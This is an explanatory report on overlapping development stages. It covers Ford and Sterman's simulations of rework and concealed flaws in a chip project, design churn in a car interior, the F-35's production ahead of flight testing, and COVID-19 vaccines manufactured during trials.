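In week 9 the manager expects to finish in another week, but only 54 tasks are sound. Reported progress then stays at 90 percent for five weeks. The project takes about 20 weeks and about 165 tasks' worth of work.

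If tests had started in week 2, the manager would have seen 58 percent progress in week 9 instead of 90 percent. The project would still have taken 20 weeks, because in this run a flaw spoils only one task, however late it is found. When stages overlap, other teams build on the flawed task before the flaw is found, so late discovery adds work as well as misleading the manager.

### Modelling the Python project

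In *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes* (1997, published as a journal article in 1998), Ford and Sterman built a version of the cycle with several connected stages. They calibrated it to a medium-sized chip project they call Python, which had four stages: product definition, design, prototype testing, and reliability and quality control.

In each stage of the model, completed work waits for a quality check. Work that passes joins a stock of approved work, which the team releases to the next stage in packages. The check misses some flaws, which a team in a later stage may discover. That team and the one that did the work then have to agree on a correction before the original team can redo it.

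Ford and Sterman traced Python's progress by counting specification items and the changes to them in successive versions. For the design stage, they used the dates and revision notes in the chip's source code. The firm considered the number of lines sensitive, so Ford and Sterman measured the code in inches of printout.

They also asked staff how much design work was possible at each point in the product definition. The marketing representative and the product architect, who worked upstream, thought the designers could start with few specifications, but the designer and the design manager thought the designers needed most of them. This disagreement had caused conflict and delays on earlier projects.

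Python was scheduled for 39 weeks but took 69. At the original deadline it was 73 percent complete, and progress then slowed from 1.8 to 0.9 percent a week. In their 1999 and 2003 papers, Ford and Sterman assumed that every stage had all the people and equipment it needed. The simulated project still stalled much as the real one had, so the syndrome can occur without a staff shortage.

### What more overlap did

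Ford and Sterman then increased the overlap by 50 percent, so that a stage that could previously do 50 percent of its work at a given point could now do 75 percent. This shortened the project by 22 percent, but a further increase of the same size shortened it by only another 6 percent. The table also includes the runs on concealment from their companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003). The week counts in the table are calculated from the delays and percentages they report, with the base run taken as 69 weeks.

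| Overlap | Known flaws concealed | Duration | Work done, as a share of the project's scope | Errors at release, as a share of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Python | half | about 69 weeks | 155% | 5% |
| 50% more | half | about 54 weeks | 127% | 6.7% |
| As in Python | none | about 62 weeks | 134% | under 1% |
| As in Python | all | about 77 weeks | 200% | 6.8% |

Ford and Sterman found that more overlap reduced the total amount of work, even though later discovery of errors spoiled more work each time. Errors passed through more stages before anyone found them, so each round of correction took longer and the teams went through fewer rounds. The drop in the number of rounds outweighed the extra work spoiled in each one. A manager who looked only at time and cost would conclude that more overlap was better on both counts, but the share of errors reaching the customer rose by about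 a third.

Part of that rise follows directly from the model's assumption that the chance of finding a flaw falls as overlap increases. Ford and Sterman based this assumption on what engineers at a large manufacturer told them: they checked less thoroughly under time pressure and sometimes put early parts into later prototypes. The assumption is plausible, but the simulation is not independent evidence for it.

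The model also assumes that the last testing stage finds every error it can detect. That stage cannot detect some mistakes in the product definition, because a chip can meet its specification and still lack a feature the customer wanted. Real tests also miss some errors they could detect, so the model's figures for errors at release may be too low.

### Why people hide flaws they know about

A flaw can also stay hidden after somebody has found it. At a major defence contractor, the weekly meeting of team leaders was known as "the liars' club", because all of them hid that their own part was late. Each hoped someone else would have to admit a problem first, so that the schedule would slip and the others could use the extra time to fix their own problems without taking blame.

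Overlap makes it harder to admit mistakes. If a team has already released its work, admitting a flaw means taking that work back from people who are building on it. Those people may run out of things to do and complain to the project's leaders. A manager who says nothing appears to be on schedule and may be able to fix the flaw quietly during a delay caused by another team. People may also put off reporting problems just to avoid paperwork. Design engineers at an electronics company regularly did so because every formal change required time-consuming document control.

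Ford and Sterman compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does so. A manager who exposes a colleague's flaw gains time while the colleague takes the blame. If all the managers expose one another, senior management blames them all. Each would be tempted to speak up if the game were played only once, but the managers work together every day and expect to meet again on later projects, so anyone who speaks up can expect retaliation. Their cooperation, which would be desirable in most such games, keeps the flaws hidden and harms the project.

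In the model, a concealed flaw passes the quality check like sound work. The next stage builds on it, and by the time testing exposes it, several teams may have to redo their work. With full concealment, simulated progress looks better through most of the original 39 weeks but later falls for ten weeks as testing reveals unreported errors from earlier stages.

Ford and Sterman also found that concealment reduces the benefit of overlap. With full concealment, 50 percent more overlap saved 11 weeks and raised errors at release from 6.8 to 9.8 percent of the project's scope. Without concealment, errors rose only from 1 to 1.4 percent, and the reported saving was almost 30 weeks. That saving looks wrong because it would cut a 62-week project to about 32 weeks, less than half of the base duration, but the paper's chart of these runs goes no lower than 70 percent. Overlap may well save more time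 when people report flaws openly, but the difference is probably much smaller than this comparison suggests.

### Which policies helped

The two 2003 papers simulated several changes, but only reducing concealment improved duration, work and errors together. Cutting it from half to none saved about seven weeks. More overlap saved twice as much time but let more errors through. Even with no concealment, the simulated project took 23 weeks longer than scheduled, because managers had planned for no repeated work between stages and had overestimated productivity.

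Ford and Sterman recommend rewarding people who disclose problems early. They also discuss other researchers' proposals, such as making the stages less dependent on one another, improving preliminary information and speeding up engineering changes. They did not simulate these proposals separately. Choosing the best times for teams to meet, as in Loch and Terwiesch's model, helps little if people withhold what they know. Hiring more staff or working overtime may make matters worse, because tired or inexperienced people make more mistakes and newcomers need training.

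Shared computer models can make some flaws hard to hide. Boeing used them to detect when two systems needed the same space inside an aircraft, but they do not prevent all late discoveries. *A Complex Systems Perspective on Concurrent Engineering* (Braha, Klein and colleagues, 2003) reports that some conflicts in Boeing's redesign of the 767-F went unnoticed for months. Changes and rework used roughly half of the labour budget, even though the paper rates Boeing's concurrent engineering practices as the best in the industry.

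### When the count of open problems goes up and down

Reports can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. *Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, 2003) models projects that divide work between local teams, which design individual parts, and a system team, which fits the parts together. The local teams report their progress continually, but the system team replies only at intervals, so between replies the local teams solve problems using outdated information. Each reply creates new problems and reopens some solved ones, so the number of open problems rises and falls instead of declining steadily, a pattern the paper calls design churn.

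With one local team, let $L(k)$ be its unfinished work in week $k$, $S(k)$ the system team's, and $H(k)$ the results that the system team has not yet passed on. In weeks without a reply,

$$L(k+1) = W_L L(k), \qquad H(k+1) = H(k) + W_{SH}S(k).$$

Every $T$ weeks the system team sends its results, and the local team's work becomes

$$L(k+1) = W_L L(k) + W_{SL}S(k) + H(k),$$

after which $H$ starts again from zero. The matrix $W_L$ gives the work that remains after a week, plus the rework that local tasks cause one another. The other two give the rework that the system team's progress causes for the local team. The system team's own workload also changes every week in response to what the local team does.

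Suppose a local team has 60 open problems and solves a fifth of them each week. After six weeks, about 16 are left. The system team's reply then adds 30, bringing the count to 46. Six weeks later it is down to 12, and a reply that adds 20 brings it to 32. A manager who reads the report just before a reply thinks the work is almost done, while one who reads it just afterwards thinks the project is in crisis. Comparing 16 with 12, or 46 with 32, shows progress better because each pair comes from the same point in the cycle.

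Yassine and colleagues applied the model to a car interior. The engineers (the local team) checked whether ten parts, such as the instrument panel and the door trim, would work and fit together. They updated the stylists (the system team) weekly, but the stylists sent back new surface data from their clay models only about every six weeks. In the base case, the slowest-settling combination of problems shrank by less than 0.6 percent a week. At that rate it would take about 120 weeks to halve, but the schedule allowed 52 weeks for the whole interior.

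Sending the surface data every six weeks instead of weekly increased the total work by about 10 percent. The instrument panel, centre console and door trim caused most of the delay, so extra effort on these parts, or weaker links between them, helped most. Yassine and colleagues advise managers against moving staff around each time the number of open problems swings, because a sudden rise may only mean that a reply has just arrived.

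### Whether a fitted model explains the delay

An obvious objection to the chip model is that Ford and Sterman fitted it to a project whose outcome they already knew. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce many different histories, including ones whose causes differ from those in the model. Their 1997 version matched the recorded progress of the four stages with an average $R^2$ of 99 percent. But cumulative progress mostly climbs from 0 to 100 percent, so a high value is fairly easy to achieve, and the last stage had only six data points.

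The estimate of concealment is especially uncertain because nobody measured how many known flaws the Python teams concealed. Ford and Sterman set the share at one half when they calibrated the model, but noted that their fieldwork suggested it was often higher. In the model, concealing a flaw has the same effect as missing it in a quality check. Python's progress could therefore look the same whether its engineers hid half of the flaws they found or found half as many and hid none. A firm can encourage honesty in the first case but needs better checks in the second.

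The different versions of the model also give different answers about the same project:

| | 1999 paper | 2003 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More overlap | 25% more shortens the project by 7% | 50% more shortens it by 22% |
| Full concealment instead of none | 11 weeks longer | 15 weeks longer |

The 2003 paper reports diminishing returns, so the first half of its increase in overlap should have saved at least 11 percent, compared with 7 percent in 1999. Changes in how Ford and Sterman represented extra overlap may explain some of the difference. Still, both versions reproduced the stall in the Python project, which suggests that a good fit does not determine how much time overlap saves or how much harm concealment does.

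The 1997 charts run to week 120 and show design progress dropping near week 70, but in the later papers the project finishes in week 69. Ford and Sterman may have counted from a different starting date.

Other mechanisms can cause the same stall. In a 1988 simulation of software projects, Tarek Abdel-Hamid traced the syndrome to managers who underestimated a project's size and could not see its true progress. Ford and Sterman reply that projects with a clear and stable scope stall too. That is a good reason to look for another cause, but it does not show what caused the stall in Python.

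In the model's favour, Ford and Sterman based its structure on earlier project models and checked with the firm's developers and managers that it matched how they worked. They used workshops with Python's staff to estimate the limits on overlap, so they could not adjust everything freely. They also decided against a closer fit, which would have required more detail than their data could support and led the model to reproduce random noise. The papers do not report a stronger test, which would be to calibrate the model on Python, leave it unchanged and see whether it predicts the delays on Rattlesnake.

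The churn model has the opposite weakness, because Yassine and colleagues did not try to reproduce the car programme's record. They compared the results with the views of engineers, who also considered the instrument panel, door trim and centre console the most complex parts. But the model's estimates of how the parts depend on one another came from a survey of the company's engineers and stylists, so some agreement was likely. The model also leaves out other causes of churn, such as changing customer requirements, staff moving between tasks and unreliable tests. A company that sees its count of open problems rise and fall would have to rule out these causes before blaming slow replies.

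## Building F-35 aircraft before flight testing was complete

When a test exposes a flaw in a chip design, engineers correct the design. If a factory is already delivering the product, the finished units also need repair. Concurrency in defence procurement carries this risk because production (the downstream stage) starts before development and flight testing (the upstream stage) have finished.

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. Much of the public evidence about its concurrency comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and has reviewed the F-35 every year since 2005.

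### Production without full-rate approval

F-35 production started in 2006. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, published that March, warned that the Pentagon was buying aircraft before flight tests had shown that the design worked. The Pentagon planned to buy 424 aircraft for more than $49 billion during low-rate initial production, the phase before it approves full-rate production.

By 2009 the Pentagon had adopted a faster purchasing plan. GAO compared the planned purchases with the expected progress of flight tests:

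| Year | Aircraft bought so far | Spent so far | Flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | $0.9 billion | under 1% |
| 2009 | 30 | $7.4 billion | 2% |
| 2010 | 62 | $15.4 billion | 9% |
| 2011 | 132 | $28.2 billion | 34% |
| 2012 | 241 | $42.5 billion | 62% |
| 2013 | 360 | $57.0 billion | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | $72.3 billion | 100% |

Testing fell behind this plan. In November 2012 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that about 34 percent of flight testing was complete, the level planned for 2011. The programme was then starting the fifth of 11 initial production lots. The planned and actual figures come from two offices that may have counted tests differently, so the slip of about a year is approximate.

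The decision to begin full-rate production was supposed to follow operational testing, which checks how an aircraft performs in realistic combat conditions. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), the Pentagon planned to make that decision in October 2019. It made the decision in March 2024, after long delays to a simulator that the remaining tests required. Production continued at more than 125 aircraft a year while those tests were unfinished, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023).

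Programme officials later put the line's maximum capacity at 156 aircraft a year, so the factory was running at about 80 percent of capacity before anyone approved full-rate production. The decision worked poorly as a release gate because production and delivery went ahead without it. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports more than 1,100 total deliveries. Of these, 110 came in 2024 and another 80 by May 2025, so Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 900 aircraft before 2024.

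### What it costs to fix finished aircraft

If a flaw costs $c$ to fix in each aircraft and the Pentagon has bought $N(t)$ aircraft when a test exposes it, the retrofit bill is up to

$$c \times N(t).$$

Under the 2009 plan, a flaw that costs $1 million per aircraft to fix would cost up to $30 million in total if tests exposed it in 2009, and up to $360 million if they exposed it in 2013. If each flight test is equally likely to expose a flaw, a flaw would affect about 260 aircraft on average. Some of those would still be on order or on the production line, where changes are usually cheaper. If testing slips by a year but purchases stay on schedule, a flaw that tests should have exposed in 2011 would affect 241 aircraft instead of 132.

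Official figures for the actual cost cover different things:

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | At least $373 million | Changes to production aircraft because of test findings up to then |
| June 2025 | Over $283 million | A request for money to correct some known defects, among other things |
| 2025 | $38 billion | Extra engine wear over the fleet's whole life, because of a cooling shortfall |

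Defense Daily reported the first figure from a review in which GAO expected design changes to stay frequent into 2019. That figure equals about 2 percent of what the 2009 plan allotted to aircraft bought through 2010, but it was only an early part of the cost because most flight tests were still to come. The $38 billion is not a retrofit cost, and adding the three figures would not give a total.

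The programme office could not give GAO a total for its known defects. Lockheed Martin files a "major variance request" when it wants to deliver an aircraft that does not fully meet the contract. By March 2025 there had been 830 different requests, and 475 were still open, some after 15 years. Officials attributed them largely to the decision to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time. Many came from durability tests, which simulate long-term use. These tests showed parts cracking, corroding or wearing out too soon.

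The programme's database did not include the cost of the fixes, how long they would take or how risky the defects were. That information was scattered across hundreds of documents. Officials told GAO that most of the defects were low risk but could not provide data to support this.

The number of closed requests overstates how much has been repaired. The office closes a request once the fix is on the production line and work on delivered aircraft has started, so some of those aircraft may still have the flaw. It can also accept a defect permanently in exchange for a concession such as a lower price. Design choices can also go uncorrected. DOT&E reported in 2012 that removing protective parts, including a coolant shutoff valve, had made the aircraft 25 percent more vulnerable. The programme was willing to reconsider the valve if the benefits justified the cost, but not the protection for a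 hydraulic system that runs on fuel.

### A cooling problem found in 2008

The F-35 uses air pressure from its engine to cool its electronics. In 2008, two years after production started, Lockheed Martin discovered that the cooling system would need more air than planned. Pratt & Whitney's engine had met its original requirements, but those were too low.

Lockheed Martin asked for an engine change in 2013. Programme officials decided it was too late, because engineers had already finished designing and verifying the engine and redesigning it would take too much time and money. The engine therefore works harder than its makers intended and wears out sooner, which accounts for the $38 billion in added costs.

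In September 2024 the programme gave Pratt & Whitney a $1.3 billion contract to prepare an engine core upgrade. That December it gave Lockheed Martin $107 million to study ways to improve the cooling system and how affordably each could be fitted to existing aircraft. Production of the engine upgrade should start in 2031 and production of the cooling upgrade in 2033, 25 years after the discovery.

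Concurrency explains only part of this delay. Changing a finished engine design would have been expensive even if the factory had built no aircraft. But every aircraft built since 2008 adds to the number that may need the upgrade.

### The case for building early

The main argument for concurrency is that the armed forces get aircraft sooner. Bogdan (2013), then head of the programme, told the Senate that 29 F-35s were already with operational and training squadrons at three locations. Pilots and mechanics could start learning to use and maintain the aircraft while flight testing continued. If the Pentagon had waited for testing to finish, the squadrons would have had to keep flying older fighters.

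Defenders also argue that a production line is hard to stop and restart. GAO's figures imply that the aircraft has about 320 suppliers. Without orders, they may take other work or lose skilled staff, and the owner of an idle factory still has to pay for its buildings and equipment. Terwiesch and colleagues described similar starvation at the carmaker, but here a whole supply chain would run out of work.

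Early production also gives manufacturers practice. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) reported that aircraft prices had fallen, which is consistent with a factory improving with experience. The Pentagon can still face large repair costs later, even if it buys the aircraft for less.

Programme officials told GAO in 2018 that it was reasonable to fix some deficiencies during production. This is probably right for minor faults, because a few hours of repair per aircraft costs less than stopping the line. The argument is weaker for critical deficiencies. Pentagon policy generally required the programme to resolve these before the full-rate production decision, but the programme planned to leave some of them until afterwards.

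### "Acquisition malpractice"

In February 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". Breaking Defense (2012) quotes him as saying it "should not have been done". He said production had started years before the first test flight. That overstates the gap, since the first F-35 flew in December 2006, but GAO's table shows that flight testing was still less than 1 percent complete a year later.

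Kendall blamed optimism about simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials had believed their design tools and models were so good that they didn't need to worry about what flight tests would find. GAO had objected in 2009 that nobody had yet shown other methods could replace so much flight testing. The diesel-engine company also relied on simulation to start work early, but it had years of results from similar engines to check its models against.

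Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the programme before Bogdan, used the milder word "miscalculation", according to IEEE Spectrum. Time's *The Pentagon’s Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline* went further than Kendall and argued that no threat had justified the rush, and that the Pentagon could have improved its older fighters until the F-35 was ready. On this view, delay would have done little harm, which removes the main reason for accepting the rework.

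GAO's Michael Sullivan told Congress that similar strategies had led to overruns and delays on other programmes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raising a Concurrency Concern*, he calls the alternative "fly before they buy".

The Pentagon kept the overlap but sought to shift some of the financial risk to the contractor. Kendall later told Senate appropriators that the Pentagon was negotiating fixed-price contracts for the sixth and seventh production lots, under which the contractor would bear any cost overruns. This would give the contractor a reason to avoid overruns but would not make testing finish any earlier.

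### What a slower F-35 might have cost

GAO names concurrency and a lack of adequate knowledge as major drivers of the F-35 programme's cost growth and delays. Their effects are hard to separate because concurrency means committing to production before that knowledge is available. The cost of concurrency also cannot be measured directly, because there is no F-35 programme that finished testing before starting production to compare it with.

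The estimated cost of acquiring the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012 and $485 billion in 2023. Officials attribute the most recent increases largely to upgrades, including work that was not in the original plan. Attributing the whole rise to concurrency would therefore overstate its effect.

A sequential programme would also have missed some defects, because mechanics found some during maintenance inspections, after the aircraft had been flying for a while. If production had started later, they might have found these defects later too, though with fewer aircraft to repair.

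The actual test dates are a poor guide to when a sequential programme would have finished. Waiting for the 2024 decision would have delayed production by 18 years, but the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to finish the simulator if it could get no aircraft until the simulator worked.

The Pentagon could also have reduced the overlap without waiting for every test. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017), GAO urged it to complete developmental testing before making significant new investments. If the Pentagon had stopped at the 62 aircraft planned through 2010 until the tests were 88 percent complete, a flaw found in 2013 would have affected 62 aircraft instead of 360, and some squadrons would still have had aircraft to train with. It is unknown whether the savings would have covered the cost of a slower production line, but this is a more realistic alternative than finishing all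 testing before production.

### Accepting aircraft without combat software

The programme repeated the overlap with an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), which gives the aircraft a faster processor, more memory and new software. Block 4, a larger set of improvements that includes new weapons and sensors, depends on TR-3. The Edge Singapore reports that TR-3 was expected in 2018 to cost $712 million and that its cost has since risen by $1.14 billion.

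Lockheed Martin put the new hardware into production aircraft before the software worked reliably. Test pilots found that the software did not always start, because of flaws in both the software and the hardware. Ground and flight tests also revealed problems with the radar and cockpit displays.

From mid-2023 the US military refused to accept these aircraft, but Lockheed Martin kept building them and parked them at its own facilities. In July 2024 the programme began accepting them, although they were not yet ready for combat. Officials considered it too risky to leave potentially more than 100 aircraft parked at the contractor's sites, and the armed forces could at least use them for training.

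Losey (2024) reported in *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* that General James Hecker, who then commanded US Air Forces in Europe, warned that the problems with TR-3 were not over. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 aircraft with TR-3. It was withholding about $5 million on each, or roughly $870 million in total, and planned to release part of the money as Lockheed Martin met criteria such as showing that the weapons worked.

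The programme planned to start installing software with limited combat capability in July 2025. Officials expected the first combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late. A set of sensors that detects threats such as missiles was also still being tested. The reduced version of Block 4 is now due in 2031 at the earliest, five years after the original date for the full version.

Everyone knew about the missing software, so it was not undiscovered rework, but the delivery figures still included aircraft without it. Aircraft delivered in 2024 arrived an average of 238 days late, up from 61 days in 2023. These averages measure delay only up to acceptance, so they exclude the additional wait before an aircraft can fight. GAO concluded that planning for high production rates while TR-3 was unfinished had contributed to the military's need to accept aircraft that lacked the software.

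The contracts did little to discourage late delivery. On earlier lots, Lockheed Martin could earn part of its on-time bonus for aircraft delivered up to 60 days late. Once it was clear that the company would miss most of the bonus on later lots, the programme redirected over $100 million of it to software laboratories and a similar amount to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. That money may have helped fix the causes of the delay, but it also gave the company another chance to earn fees it was about to lose.

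According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 decline partly on new aircraft that the programme had accepted with late software, and partly on scarce parts and corrosion work. The programme office also reported that continuous development had left several configurations in service, each with its own maintenance practices and parts. GAO does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

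GAO completed another review of F-35 production and modernisation on 25 June 2026, but the Pentagon decided that it contained restricted information and blocked its publication. Congress's four defence committees received the report, but only its title is public (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*, 2026). Britain flies the F-35 and helps develop it, but its defence ministry had not seen the report by September (Allison, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026).

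## Making COVID-19 vaccines before trial results were known

In 2020 the US government paid for the production of COVID-19 vaccines before testing had finished, as it had with the F-35. The F-35 reached squadrons while its tests were still running, but nobody outside the vaccine trials could receive a dose until the results were in. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the defence and health departments announced in May 2020, aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

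### Which steps overlapped

A new vaccine normally goes through laboratory and animal studies, then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 usually checks safety in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 involves up to a few hundred, and phase 3 can involve thousands. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results and the manufacturing process. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies follow this order partly to limit their financial risk, because each phase is expensive and helps show whether the next is likely to succeed.

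*How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) describes how companies and governments accepted more of that risk during the pandemic. The table combines King's account with GAO's.

| Step | Usual timing | Under Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least three of the six companies started phase 1 with some studies unfinished |
| Phase 3 | After a review of phase 2 that can take months | All five companies that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before phase 1 ended |
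| Preparing the manufacturing process | Later in development | Before phase 1 results |
| Large-scale manufacture | After the trials | During the trials |

All six companies still collected early safety and antibody results from small groups of volunteers before giving their vaccines to thousands.

Most of the overlap risked only money, but starting human trials before the animal studies had ended also exposed volunteers to some risk. To reduce that risk, companies relied on results from earlier vaccines that used the same underlying technology, or platform. One company had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies of its platform.

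Another company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that volunteers tolerated and that was likely to work, knowing it might be higher than necessary. Krishnan and colleagues would call this preemptive overlapping, because the company fixed the dose early and accepted a somewhat worse product.

Pfizer's vaccine needs tiny fat particles to carry its genetic material into cells, and a special mixer forms them. King explains that Pfizer had no time to develop a larger mixer, so it expanded production by running many of the existing type in parallel.

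### From genetic sequence to authorisation

Moderna's vaccine took 340 days from its final genetic design to emergency authorisation.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and government scientists finalise the design, about two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | The first phase 1 volunteer receives the vaccine | 63 |
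| End of July | Phase 3 begins | about 200 |
| August | The government orders 100 million doses | |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 340 |

The first two dates come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. BioCentury reports that sceptics of Operation Warp Speed said no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years.

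King lists the causes of the speed but does not estimate how much each contributed. Earlier research is probably the main reason that only nine weeks passed before phase 1. Scientists already knew from related coronaviruses that the spike protein was a good target, and companies had worked on messenger RNA vaccines like Moderna's for about two decades.

Overlap and faster reviews saved time between the trial phases. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it spent three weeks. The faster review, which is distinct from overlap, saved about five months. If the company had saved as much between phases 1 and 2, the total would be around ten months. This rough figure is a small part of the reduction if development was cut from ten years to one, but a sizeable part if it was cut from four years to one.

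High infection rates shortened phase 3 because an efficacy trial cannot end until enough volunteers have fallen ill. If $N$ volunteers receive a placebo and a share $\lambda$ of them falls ill each month, collecting $E$ cases in that group takes about

$$\frac{E}{N\lambda}$$

months. Suppose that a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo. It takes two months if 0.5 percent fall ill each month, but 20 months if only 0.05 percent do. These figures are invented, but they show how a widespread disease can save more time than overlapping the phases.

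The effects of funding and overlap are hard to separate because public funding made much of the overlap affordable. Early manufacture also brought forward the date of vaccination more than the date of authorisation. The first Americans outside the trials received Pfizer's vaccine on 14 December, three days after the FDA authorised it, which would have been impossible if the factories had waited for the decision before making it.

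Production still fell well short of the target. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 and 226 million by 29 March. Novavax's manufacturing took longer than its trials, even with an early start. The company had no large factory of its own and struggled to get consistent purity from its many manufacturing partners. It announced 90 percent efficacy in June 2021, but King reports that the FDA did not clear its vaccine until July 2022.

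### Holding doses until the trials were far enough along

A vaccine normally needs a full FDA licence before a company can market it in the United States. In an emergency, the FDA can authorise temporary use on less evidence, and in October 2020 it published what it expected to see. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), a later version of that guidance, includes these conditions:

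- The vaccine should reduce cases by at least 50 percent in a phase 3 trial, with a lower confidence bound above 30 percent.
- Phase 3 follow-up should last a median of at least two months after the final dose.
- The company should follow well over 3,000 vaccinated people for serious side effects for at least a month after that dose.
- Each factory should meet manufacturing standards.

Krause and Gruber (2020), both FDA officials, defended the two-month minimum follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to observe and assess them. Krause and Gruber acknowledged arguments for longer follow-up, since some of the vaccines used technologies new to licensed vaccines. A full licence generally requires at least six months of follow-up.

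Authorisation was a real release gate, but it required less safety follow-up than usual, so some of that follow-up overlapped with public use. Early release can also damage the remaining tests, because volunteers who may have received a placebo have a reason to leave the trial and get the vaccine. Krause and Gruber argued that authorisation should not by itself lead companies to vaccinate the placebo group, and the FDA asked companies to plan for volunteers who left.

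The FDA's standard for emergency authorization of a vaccine came under pressure before any company had applied. President Trump had often suggested that a vaccine would be available before the election on 3 November. Moderna and Pfizer had started phase 3 at the end of July, so only their first volunteers would have completed the two months of follow-up by the end of October (Medical Xpress, 2020). RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance. Two administration officials denied this to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020).

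The guidance was not legally binding, and the FDA is part of the health department that helped run Operation Warp Speed. Even so, the FDA published the two-month rule and based the December authorisations on a median of two months' follow-up. At the phone company, the launch date was fixed, so a delay would have shortened testing, whereas the FDA let the politically convenient date pass.

### Paying for vaccines that might fail

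A failed vaccine trial could make the whole early stock worthless, whereas a bad test result in the diesel-engine example meant reworking part of a design. If the trial succeeded, making the doses early wasted nothing because the country needed them anyway.

Suppose that a candidate succeeds with probability $p$, that early manufacture brings vaccination forward by $s$ days, and that the early doses cost $M$. With $c_d$ as the cost of a day's delay, early manufacture is worthwhile on average if

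$$p\,c_d\,s > (1-p)\,M.$$

Moderna's first 100 million doses cost about $1.2 billion. If the vaccine had a one-in-four chance of working and an early start saved 90 days (both invented figures), early manufacture would pay off if each day of delay cost more than $40 million. That threshold is small compared with the more than $2 trillion in relief that Congress approved in March 2020. But this calculation includes only wasted doses as the cost of failure. Without a release gate to keep a failed vaccine from being used, it would also have to include the harm from an ineffective or unsafe vaccine.

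The government backed six candidates on three platforms in case some failed. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 82 percent. The true odds depend on how much the candidates shared weaknesses, such as a flaw in a common platform.

GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) sets out the terms of the first production awards, each for 100 million doses.

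| Company | Award | Payment before authorisation | FDA authorisation by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | $1.95 billion | No | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | Yes | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | $1 billion | Yes | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | Yes | None |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Yes | None |
| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion | Yes | None |

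Pfizer itself took the risk of making these doses, while the other five companies received money as they reached agreed milestones. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to the whole effort, including distribution.

The loss was smaller than the $4.6 billion in production awards to the three companies without authorisation, because the government could end the agreements and pay mainly for completed work. AstraZeneca's vaccine also became one of the most widely used outside the United States, with nearly three billion doses produced by the end of 2021. Sanofi and GSK's candidate is not among the 32 vaccines that King lists as authorised anywhere by then.

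### The Baltimore plant

The largest known loss of doses came from manufacturing failures rather than failed trials. Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredient for the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines at a plant in Baltimore. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reports in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) that Emergent received a $628 million government contract in May 2020, a month after inspectors had warned of mould, poorly disinfected equipment and inadequately trained staff. Three more rounds of audits that summer and autumn found critical problems, but production went ahead. Between September and December, contamination and equipment failures ruined 15 batches, equivalent to about 61 million doses.

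The published count of destroyed doses rose as investigators learned more:

| Date of count | Doses | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | More than 85 million | |
| May 2022 | About 390 million | Includes about 240 million lost in late 2020 and early 2021, 90 million lost later and 60 million that expired in quarantine |
| August 2022 | 525.2 million | Adds 135 million made between August 2021 and February 2022 |

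The first count comes from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Maloney and Clyburn Expand Emergent BioSolutions Investigation* (2021), and the breakdown of the second comes from The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility*. Democrats led both committees and criticised the Trump administration's contract, but they based the final total on information from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds* (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022) describes the May figure as the key component for up to that many doses, so the doses counted were not all finished vials.

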